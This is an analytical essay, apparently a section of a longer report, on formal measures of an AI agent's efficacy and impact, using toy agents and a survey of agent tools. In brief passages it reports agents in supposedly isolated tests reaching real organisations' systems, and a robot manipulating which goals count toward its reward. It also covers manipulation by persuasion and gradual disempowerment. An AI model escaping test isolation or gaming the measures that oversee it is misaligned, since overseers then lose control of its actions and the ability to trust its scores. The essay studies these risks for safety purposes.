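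EELMA has a practical advantage over the other measures because it needs only transcripts, which many companies already keep. Training the predictors added about 5% to the cost of collecting the WebArena runs, and the estimates stabilized with about half the data. But a transcript covers only what the agent itself sees and does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence on what others believe and decide, which is the main way a purely advisory agent affects the world.

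## Fitting the formal model to a tool-using agent

Every measure so far requires a list of the agent's states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a choice of how far ahead to look. Even EELMA, which works from transcripts, needs a rule for where one action ends and the next begins, and a discount rate for later observations. A row in a table was enough to specify the toy deployments, but these choices are much harder for an office agent with a browser, an e-mail account and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). They can also affect the score more than the agent does.

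### What counts as one action

A language model writes one token at a time, so by default its list of actions is its whole vocabulary, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts this with treating a complete reply as a single action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates plain text from operations such as tool calls, and allows one operation to consist of several smaller ones.

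These descriptions are meant for training agents, but in a measure of efficacy, the choice between them sets the length of a time step. Suppose Payer needs 20 tokens to write a transfer call, and γ is 0.9. If a step is a call, Payer can transfer the money in one step, so the discounted reachability of the state where the money is gone is 0.9, and Payer's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If a step is a token, the discounted reachability drops to 0.12, and empowerment is zero over any horizon shorter than 20 steps. Raising γ to 0.995 and lengthening the horizon would correct both figures, but only if every call had the same length.

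A script can also do the work of many calls. Suppose an agent can e-mail any of 1,000 customers. If each call sends one message, one step has 1,001 possible outcomes, since either one customer has a message or nobody does. That is about 10 bits. If a call can run a script, the agent can e-mail any combination of customers in one step, which gives it 1,000 bits. Over 1,000 steps, either kind of agent has 1,000 bits. They differ in speed, which a horizon measured in hours would show better than one measured in calls.

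Listing what a script can do is harder still. A payment tool takes a few inputs, and its developer can write down what each one does. A shell accepts any program, including one that installs software or connects to another machine, so it has no finite list of effects. Checking each script beforehand doesn't solve this in general, because computer scientists have proved that no procedure can work out what every program will do from its text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes methods that block any token that would break a required format. These methods can guarantee a well-formed command, but a well-formed command can still delete a database. Listing what the agent's account has permission to change may be more practical than listing the commands the agent can type.

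Even that list can become outdated during a run. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "adaptive repertoire" for the ways an agent can interact with its environment. The repertoire grows when the environment offers something new or when the agent learns a new use for something it already has. An office agent might download a program or write its own tool.

### An inventory of 177,000 tools

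An agent's tools can be listed, even though nobody can list every effect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) presents the largest such list to date, covering 177,436 tools that work with the Model Context Protocol. Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and pages that were not servers. That left 19,388 servers from November 2024 to February 2026. Monthly download counts were available for 3,854 of them.

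Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three classes, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 81% of the time:

| Class | What the tool does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds or reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%.

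Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that sends a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a browser or runs any code. General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of all tools but 45.4% of downloads, and their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved the ability to act. The tools whose effects are hardest to list are therefore also among the most popular. (Human reviewers agreed with the model's labels for generality only 72% of the time.)

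To estimate stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, the ratings apply to whole occupations rather than individual tools, and Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with less risky tasks, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

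A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent used it. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server that splits a browser into twenty tools for clicking, typing and so on seems to count twenty times as much as a server with a single command-line tool. The data also omit private tools, and the download counts miss servers that people use remotely without installing. Stein acknowledges that the method can't track what agents do with general-purpose tools, so the inventory will become less informative if those tools' share of use keeps growing.

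A tool inventory captures part of the control factor, namely the kinds of change an agent has the means to make. It handles the toy deployments fairly well. It separates Reader, which has only perception tools, from the other three, which have action tools. The occupation ratings would probably place Payer above Logger, which the exact measures can't do without weights from outside the model. But the inventory leaves out competence and permissions. The same e-mail tool can do far more from a chief executive's account than from an intern's. The inventory also classifies tools one at a time, although a tool that reads passwords and a tool that fills in login forms can do more together than separately.

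### How finely to describe the world

The list of states can change a score as much as the list of actions. Suppose every transfer by Payer has one of 1,024 receipt numbers, and the modeller treats each number as a separate final state. The amount and the recipient stay the same, and nobody cares about the number. The scores depend on whether the agent selects the number or the bank assigns it at random:

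| Measure | No receipt numbers | Agent selects the number | Bank assigns it at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 2 | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| Largest relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.625 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Individual power, in bits | 1 | 10.0 | 0.001 |

(Relative reachability is undiscounted here, POWER uses independent uniform rewards, and individual power treats each state as a goal, with an exponent of 2.)

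If the agent selects the number, all five scores rise, as POWER and empowerment did when the model recorded the minute of the transfer. If the bank assigns it at random, only empowerment keeps its original value, because the number carries no information about what the agent did. POWER falls a little, since a random draw from 1,024 unrelated rewards averages about 1/2. Relative reachability and individual power fall almost to zero because the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any particular number.

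Models built for training can make this worse. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines a state as the history of the agent's interactions. A history only gets longer, so no state recurs, and Drafter can never return to the state before an edit. Over a long run, Drafter's largest relative reachability would be 0.25 instead of 0. Reader would score 0.11 just because opening a file gives it a different history from doing nothing.

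The usual reply is state abstraction, which groups similar states in a way that, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it, doesn't change anything important about the problem. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a range of groupings, from fine to coarse. The finest, bisimulation, merges two states only if they give the same rewards and each action is equally likely to lead from either state to any given group. If no goal depends on the receipt number, bisimulation merges all 1,024 final states, and Payer has two states again.

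The coarsest grouping merges all states in which the same action is best. This may be enough for choosing actions, but it doesn't work for measuring efficacy. If Drafter's goal is to have version C in place, the best action from every version is to install C. All four states then merge into one, and Drafter appears unable to change anything.

Both groupings depend on the rewards, so someone still has to choose the goals first, as with POWER and individual power.

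Merging states can also make the model's predictions wrong, because the merged state may leave out something that affects what happens next. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two states are merged even though they lead to different places. Predicting the next state then requires knowing what came before the merged state.

An office agent has this problem with passwords. Leaving knowledge out of the state did no harm for Reader, which could not act on what it read. But if an agent also has a payment form, the same login attempt succeeds if it has read the password and fails if it hasn't. One solution is to use a detailed description, which includes what the agent knows, to predict what happens, and a coarser one, which covers only the money, for scoring.

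To limit the impact of a very powerful AI, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a much larger description of the world. It would contain millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds in which all the measurements match belong to the same group. The AI's impact is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any group by being switched on. They exclude measurements tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use, and hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the others.

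With this formula, extra detail can hide an effect. If ten coin flips are added to Payer's world, no combination of money and coins has a probability above 1/1,024, so transferring the money with certainty scores only about 0.001. Half the sum of the differences over all the groups is 1, regardless of the number of coins. Armstrong and Levinstein say, however, that softer versions of their maximum could work.

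They also suggest a method that doesn't require choosing what to measure: estimate how much randomly sampled data from the future someone would need to tell whether the AI had been on. If its effect appears in a single record, a random sample of half the records has an even chance of including it. If the effect appears in 1,000 records, a sample of about 0.07% gives the same chance. This measures how widely an effect spreads, so a mass mailing would count for more than one very large payment.

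Whoever chooses the abstraction can considerably influence the score. A developer that wants a low score could use one state, "customer record changed", for both a corrected typo and a deleted account. An outside evaluator has less reason to do this but knows less about the system. Lindner and colleagues raise a further difficulty for training: an advanced system might change how it represents the world. Its designers would then no longer control the level of detail.

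### Where the agent ends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent as having three parts: a model that plans, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that provides tools and sometimes memory. An evaluator has to decide which parts belong to the agent and which to its environment.

There is often more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary between agent and environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They argue that nearly all agents allow many plausible boundaries, that important quantities change with the boundary, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing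 one are defensible. Their argument is philosophical and concerns agency, but it also applies to efficacy. Suppose Payer keeps a file of ten yes-or-no notes to itself. Payer's empowerment over the world is 1 bit if the file is part of the agent and 11 bits if it is part of the environment.

The model can also be wrong about the limits of the environment. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real organisations' systems. The agents could reach states that the model of the test excluded, and no calculation on that model could have revealed the error. The isolation of a test is an assumption about networks and permissions, and someone has to check it separately.

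### Chance and other people

Even with a complete list of states and actions, we still have to estimate the probability of each outcome. Trials can do this for common outcomes but not for rare ones. If an action does no damage in 300 trials, its true rate of damage could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 incidents in a million uses. Simulation makes it easier to run more trials. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the environment. As with ToolEmu, the accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulation matches the real environment.

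Many of an office agent's effects depend on people. Suppose Payer can only ask for a transfer, once, and the customer approves a certain share of requests:

| Share of requests approved | Payer's empowerment over the money, in bits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1 |

An approval step lowers Payer's grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, but it reduces Payer's empowerment by only 4% if the customer approves 99% of requests.

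The model needs more than the average approval rate, because a customer might approve every request for $10 and refuse every request for $10,000. Approval may also depend on the wording, which the agent chooses, so a full model would have to predict how a person responds to every possible message. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* treats text as output that doesn't directly alter the external state, but text can have large effects once somebody acts on it. Under any measure based on the best possible policy, the agent gets credit for sending the most persuasive message that exists, just as Reader gets credit for typing the right password at the first attempt. Measures based on the agent's actual behaviour avoid this, but they require evidence about how people respond to it.

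Other AI agents add to the uncertainty. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first kind, an evaluator can test how the other agents respond. In open environments, the evaluator may not know which agents the office agent will meet. Developers can also change those agents at any time, so the estimated probabilities may soon be out of date.

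### How far ahead to look

Empowerment measured over a short horizon can leave out what an agent could do after gaining access. Suppose an agent can pay only after it has read a password in a file. Its empowerment over the money is zero for a horizon of one step and 1 bit for a horizon of two. If it has to find ten credentials in turn before it can pay, its empowerment is zero for any horizon shorter than eleven steps. An evaluation that stopped after ten steps would give this agent the same score as Reader.

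Delayed effects cause a similar error. If Payer can schedule a transfer for 30 days later, the money is still in the account after a week whatever Payer does. A one-week horizon therefore gives Payer an empowerment of zero unless the state includes pending orders.

The measure also depends on what the model assumes the agent does after its first action. In the rollouts for attainable utility preservation, the agent acts once and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent can jump but can't prepare to land. They suggest letting it continue with its current policy instead. For efficacy, this would reflect more realistically what the agent is likely to do, but it would leave out anything the current policy never tries. To measure capacity, the evaluator would have to consider other plans as well.

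A very long horizon has the opposite problem, because small actions can have large effects that nobody could have planned. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to an unpredictable voter on the day of a close election. Partly because of the apricots, the voter chooses Alice, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, since many minor events could have decided the election, so they look for changes that someone could predict in advance. Under a measure that assumes perfect foresight, anyone who could choose this voter's breakfast would count as controlling the election.

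A reasonable horizon might be the time someone would need to notice what the agent was doing and stop it. That could be minutes for a closely monitored trading agent and weeks for an agent that edits old records.

### What more data could settle

One way to sort these difficulties is to ask whether two evaluation teams with unlimited data would still disagree.

| Better estimation could settle | Someone has to decide |
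|---|---|
| What a script changes on a particular system | Which differences between states count |
| Whether a test environment is really isolated | Whether notes and helper agents belong to the agent |
| Which credentials the agent can find and use | How many hours or days ahead to look |
| How people respond to the agent's requests | Whether an effect that a person approved counts as the agent's |

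Data can settle only part of some problems. For example, it can show how often a customer approves requests, but not how much of the responsibility for the result should go to the agent.

A shared convention would make scores easier to compare even if it were partly arbitrary, but teams using different conventions could agree on every fact about two agents and still disagree about which has more efficacy. For example, Drafter has 2 bits of empowerment, while Payer has 1 bit if its receipt numbers don't count and 10 bits if they do and the agent can choose them.

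## Which outcomes count, and for whom

Payer can give away someone's money and Logger can only add a trivial line to a log, yet the exact measures scored them equally until someone added information about what matters. A short argument explains why:

1. Payer and Logger have the same states, actions and transition probabilities, apart from the names.
2. A measure that uses only these gives both the same number.
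3. Payer has more efficacy than Logger.
4. So no such measure captures efficacy.

Premise 2 is nearly a tautology, since renaming the states cannot change a calculation that doesn't use their names. But the conclusion is fairly narrow, because a measure that fails on this pair might still rank many other pairs correctly.

### Efficacy as bare control

One could deny that Payer has more efficacy, since both agents control a single yes-or-no fact, and how much that fact matters could be a separate question for whoever assesses the risk. The usual definitions of an agent give this view some support. The seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect from computer science refer to sensing, planning and acting on an environment, and none measures an agent by the importance of what it changes.

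But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include importance in efficacy because they want to match safeguards to risk. If efficacy meant only control, a safety team would need a second number for the stakes, and only that number would separate Payer from Logger. Using two numbers would work, and the dispute seems to be mostly about the word "efficacy". But even counting how many things an agent controls requires a judgement about which differences count, as with Payer's receipt numbers.

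### Adding the consequences

A more ambitious reply is that the two-state model of Payer leaves too much out. Money has more consequences than a log line, so a fuller model would give the two agents different structures.

We can test this by adding consequences to the model. Suppose the customer will spend the money next week on one of eight things, and the choice is random as far as Payer can tell. The model now has ten states: money unspent, eight purchases, and money transferred.

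| Measure | Payer, two states | Payer, with purchases | Logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Relative reachability is undiscounted, and POWER uses independent uniform rewards with γ close to 1.)

The structures now differ, but Payer scores no higher than Logger on any measure and lower on two. This is because Payer cannot choose among the purchases, just as it could not choose among receipt numbers that the bank assigns at random. Later events that depend on the agent's action only through where the money is can never raise empowerment, because they cannot carry more information about the action than the money's location does.

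The scores would rise if Payer could steer the consequences, for instance by choosing who gets the money. A measure of how widely an effect spreads, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's sampling method, would also rise, because a payment leaves traces in many records. But it would rise for a trivial log line too, if a backup system copied the line to 1,000 servers.

An evaluator might also test Payer with play money in a copy of a bank where every action has the same result as in the real one. The better the copy, the closer the two models are to being identical, although only the agent in the real bank can hurt anybody. A model of the whole world would distinguish the two agents, because real people are connected to the real bank. The reply therefore shows that a complete enough model gives different structures, but not that the more consequential agent would get the higher score.

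### Counting options in economics

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. They proposed three conditions, which van Hees (2004) sets out in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*:

- Any two sets with only one option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
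- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they imply that sets must be ranked by how many options they contain. Any single option ties with any other. Adding the same third option to both gives two pairs that also tie, and repeating this step shows that all sets of equal size tie. The second condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

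The third condition is the one that equates Payer with Logger. The single outcomes "money kept, log blank" and "money transferred, log blank" tie. Adding "money kept, line added" to each gives two sets that must also tie, even though the first offers a choice about a log line and the second a choice about money.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "naive" and, according to van Hees, thought the third condition should be dropped. In their example, a red car adds little for someone who already has a blue car, but much more for someone who has only a train.

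The obvious repair is to take account of how different the options are, but this is harder than it looks. Suppose we can permit Payer to make transfers of $100, $200, $300 or $400, and we measure how far an amount is from a set by the gap to its nearest member. Replace the third condition with two rules. If two sets tie, a new option helps more where it is farther from what is already there. If one set is ahead, it stays ahead when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. Now build the same two sets in different orders:

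1. Begin with {100} and {400}, which tie. Add 300 to both. It is farther from 100, so {100, 300} beats {300, 400}. Then add 200, which is equally far from both sets, so {100, 200, 300} beats {200, 300, 400}.
2. Begin again, but add 200 first. It is farther from 400, so {200, 400} beats {100, 200}. Then add 300, which is again equally far from both, so {200, 300, 400} beats {100, 200, 300}.

The two results contradict each other. Van Hees finds similar contradictions with the other distance measures he examines. POWER avoids them by assigning every set a number, which guarantees a consistent ranking, but it must break one of these rules in some cases.

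The economist Amartya Sen objected, more basically, that counting options ignores preferences. If we only count options, three good job offers give someone as much freedom as three dreadful ones. Van Hees answers that preferences affect the value of someone's freedom but not how much of it they have, which is the bare-control reply again.

In the case of freedom, the person who has the options is normally also the one who benefits from them, so it is clear whose preferences would count. The analogy with an AI agent fails here, because Payer's own preferences, if it has any, don't indicate how much the transfer matters. If a measure of efficacy includes the quality of outcomes, it has to be their quality for the people affected.

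### Where the weights go

Relative reachability and attainable utility have a common form that leaves room for weights, as Krakovna and colleagues point out:

d = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual) )

Here each x is a "source of value", which can be a state or a reward function. Vₓ is how reachable the state is, or how much of the reward the agent could get, and wₓ is the weight given to x. The function f either counts only losses or takes the absolute value of any change.

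Weighting each state, as they suggest, helps less than one would hope. Consider an agent with both Payer's and Logger's tools, whose world has four states: the money is kept or gone, and the log is blank or has a line. Someone who cares only about the money would put half the weight on each of the two states where it is kept. Transferring the money loses both states and scores 1. But adding the line loses "money kept, log blank", so it scores 1/2 even though this person doesn't care about the log.

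Weighting facts instead of states fixes this. Let x be "the money is kept", with a weight of 0.99, or "the log is blank", with a weight of 0.01. The transfer now scores 0.99 and the line 0.01. The general form allows this, although the result is no longer a sum over states.

Each of the other measures also has a place for judgements of importance:

| Measure | Where importance enters | Effect on Payer and Logger |
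|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | The auxiliary rewards | Larger rewards for money raise Payer's share in a shared model |
| POWER | The distribution of rewards | A wider range for money raises Payer's score |
| Empowerment | The choice of sensor | A sensor that shows only the money gives Logger 0 |
| Individual power | The family of goals | Goals about money alone give Logger 0 |

A noisy sensor also gives empowerment something like a graded weight on outcomes. If the sensor misreads the log 40% of the time, Logger's empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.03 bits. But noise can only lower scores, so Payer's two outcomes give it at most 1 bit, whether the payment is $10 or $10 million.

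### Who sets the weights

POWER shows most clearly how much work the weights do. Draw each of Payer's two rewards uniformly from 0 to 100, and leave the range at 0 to 1 for the other deployments:

| Deployment | POWER at the start | Average if the agent does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logger | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Drafter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Payer | 66.7 | 50 | 16.7 |

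This is finally the order one would expect. But Payer scores exactly 100 times as much as Logger only because someone chose the number 100 for its rewards. For an agent with two outcomes, the difference is always a sixth of the range, whatever the general level of the rewards. If Payer's rewards ran from 1,000 to 1,100, the result would still be 16.7, since the agent would collect the first 1,000 whatever it did.

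People can disagree a lot about the weight and still agree on the ranking. Payer ranks above Drafter whenever its range is more than 1.8 times as wide as Drafter's. If a bank proposes a range of 10 for Payer, the customer proposes 100 and a consumer group proposes 1,000, Payer scores 1.7, 16.7 and 167 respectively, and ranks first each time.

A threshold is different, because whether a score passes it can depend on how the three proposals are combined. If a rule requires extra safeguards above a score of 50, the average of the proposals (370) gives 61.7 and the rule applies, but the median (100) gives only 16.7. Using the average also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the consumer group says 10,000 instead of 1,000, the score based on the average rises to 562, while the median doesn't change. The median seems safer for this purpose, and it would be better still to publish all three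 scores.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie the importance of an environment to the parts of life that people value most, including their well-being and social structures. They want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine the scale. That list should probably also include the people whose money an agent can move.

The agent should have no influence over which outcomes count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for people's ability to attain their goals can increase its reward by manipulating which goals are counted.

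### What an agent can do to other people's options

We could avoid weighting outcomes by asking how much an agent can change what other people are able to do. Let P be any capacity measure, computed for a person and not for the agent:

effect on a person = max over the agent's policies of | P(given the policy) − P(if the agent does nothing) |

This formula is an extrapolation from work that uses P for other purposes. For example, let P be the customer's empowerment. The customer has eight ways to use the money, can set the draft to any of four versions, and has no access to the log.

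| Deployment | The most it can do to the customer's options | Effect, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Nothing | 0 |
| Drafter | Overwrite every version the customer chooses | 2 |
| Payer | Transfer the money before the customer spends it | 3 |
| Logger | Nothing | 0 |

Payer now scores above Logger, even though no one specified that money is important. The model of Payer's consequences is the same one that failed earlier, except that it now treats the customer's spending as the customer's choice instead of as noise.

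The formula also avoids several earlier faults. Giving Payer a tool to recall the money cannot lower Payer's score, because Payer can still transfer the money and not recall it. If the customer holds the tool instead, Payer's score falls, as it should. An agent that permanently ends its own session takes nothing from anybody, so it scores 0. An agent that builds a helper to move the money still gets the full 3 bits, provided the model predicts what the helper will do.

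We can make the same change to attainable utility by computing the values of the auxiliary goals for the customer instead of the agent. *Be Considerate* takes a similar approach. With uniform rewards, the customer's POWER is 8/9 before the transfer and 1/2 after it, a drop of 0.39.

The results still depend on how finely the customer's options are described. If the customer distinguishes 1,000 wordings of the draft, Drafter's effect rises to 10 bits and passes Payer's. If the customer could also write in the log, Logger's permanent line would remove the option of leaving the log blank, and Logger would score 1 bit.

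Effects on different people should also stay separate. If the transfer gives the recipient the same eight uses for the money, the customer loses 3 bits and the recipient gains 3, so the total change is zero even if the transfer was a theft.

### Assistants that raise people's empowerment

Researchers have mostly used measures of people's power as objectives for an assistant. This approach is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace this line of work. Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that keeping people's empowerment high could be part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. As a stand-in for channel capacity, they used the diversity of final states the person can reach. Myers and colleagues later scaled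 up the approach with learned predictions of how the person's actions affect future states.

Because of the same feature, an assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer to give someone control of irrelevant switches, as in the example with the doors. It may also miss a badly wired interface. In a case that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, someone shuffles the key bindings at random, but the keys still carry the same amount of information about the results.

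Helping one person may harm others. In a recent preprint that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. Someone who scored this assistant only by its effect on its user would miss the loss to the bystander.

### Several agents at once

When other agents act in the same environment, an agent's own empowerment depends on what they do. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) model this as a set of radio links that interfere with one another. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future, and everyone else's actions are noise. In the simplest version, with one continuous action and one reading, the capacity is

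½ · log₂( 1 + signal / (background noise + interference) )

With a signal strength of 15, background noise of 1 and no other agents, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of 4 from another agent reduces this to 1 bit. Each agent's best way of spreading its effort depends on what the others do, so the calculation updates each agent's allocation in turn until none can gain by changing only its own.

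Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each an agent with a motor at its hinge. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to hold itself upright while restraining the weaker one. With motors of similar strength, both could stand up, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could stand up even when its own motor was too weak to lift it.

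Another simulation used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours do. Without further control, the flock settled on one direction and average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a separate run, 100 agents worked to empower a single leader. The leader moved against the rest, who gave up their own freedom of direction.

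These results depend on the sensor, which showed each agent only its own angle. In earlier work that rewarded agents for the number of different views they could reach, the flock stayed together and aligned. Shah and colleagues also leave measuring influence over others to future work. But their framework implies that one can't determine an agent's efficacy from its list of tools, because the same permissions give it less control in a crowded market than in an empty one.

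### Small losses that add up

Scoring agents one at a time can miss a large combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control through many individually unremarkable transfers to AI systems. Suppose a company makes 1,000 kinds of decision and introduces 200 agents, each of which takes over a different five. Each agent reduces the staff's control by only 0.5%, so none would trigger an alarm, but together they take over every decision.

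Tracking the people makes more sense. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest doing this with their bound, which is computed from logged success rates. If Drafter's success rate fell from 90% to 60%, the bound would drop from 1.37 to 0.40 bits. They propose using the bound only for monitoring, because a system rewarded on its own measurement will corrupt that measurement.

An agent's high success rate could also hide a loss of skill among the people who rely on it. Suppose a shop's agent sets prices exactly as the owner asks, and after two years nobody on the staff remembers how to set them. The agent's success rate would still be 100%, so someone would have to measure what the staff can do with the agent switched off to detect the loss.

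### Effects that leave the options intact

The main objection to all of this is that an agent can affect people greatly without taking away any of their options. In the simplest case, it replaces one thing with another. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes a vase off a conveyor belt and puts a dish of sushi in its place, or the reverse. The number of reachable states may stay the same, so empowerment may not reflect the loss. Likewise, an agent that swapped the customer's money for eight useless vouchers would leave the customer with 3 bits of empowerment. Comparing the person's ability to attain each goal separately, as relative reachability does for states, would detect the swap.

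Persuasion is harder to measure, because an adviser may talk the customer into a terrible purchase while all eight options remain available. Suppose the customer follows its advice 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the eight at random. The adviser has no effect on the customer's options, but its empowerment over what the customer buys is 1.08 bits. Shah and colleagues point to a related quantity from Jaques and colleagues (2019), who rewarded agents for changing what other agents do, whether or not the change helped anyone. A measure of efficacy therefore needs to cover how far an agent can steer people's choices as well as how far it can limit them, though neither quantity distinguishes good advice from manipulation.

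Some harms change neither options nor choices. If an agent publishes someone's medical records, the person may live exactly as before and still be badly wronged. A defender of option-based measures can answer that the person has lost the option of keeping the illness private. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. "Nobody learns my diagnosis" and "I am not in pain this week" would both be goals of this kind.

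With enough such goals, the measure can cover almost any harm. But somebody has to think of each goal beforehand and decide whether to include it and how many near-duplicates to allow. These choices reintroduce the weights that using other people's options seemed to make unnecessary.
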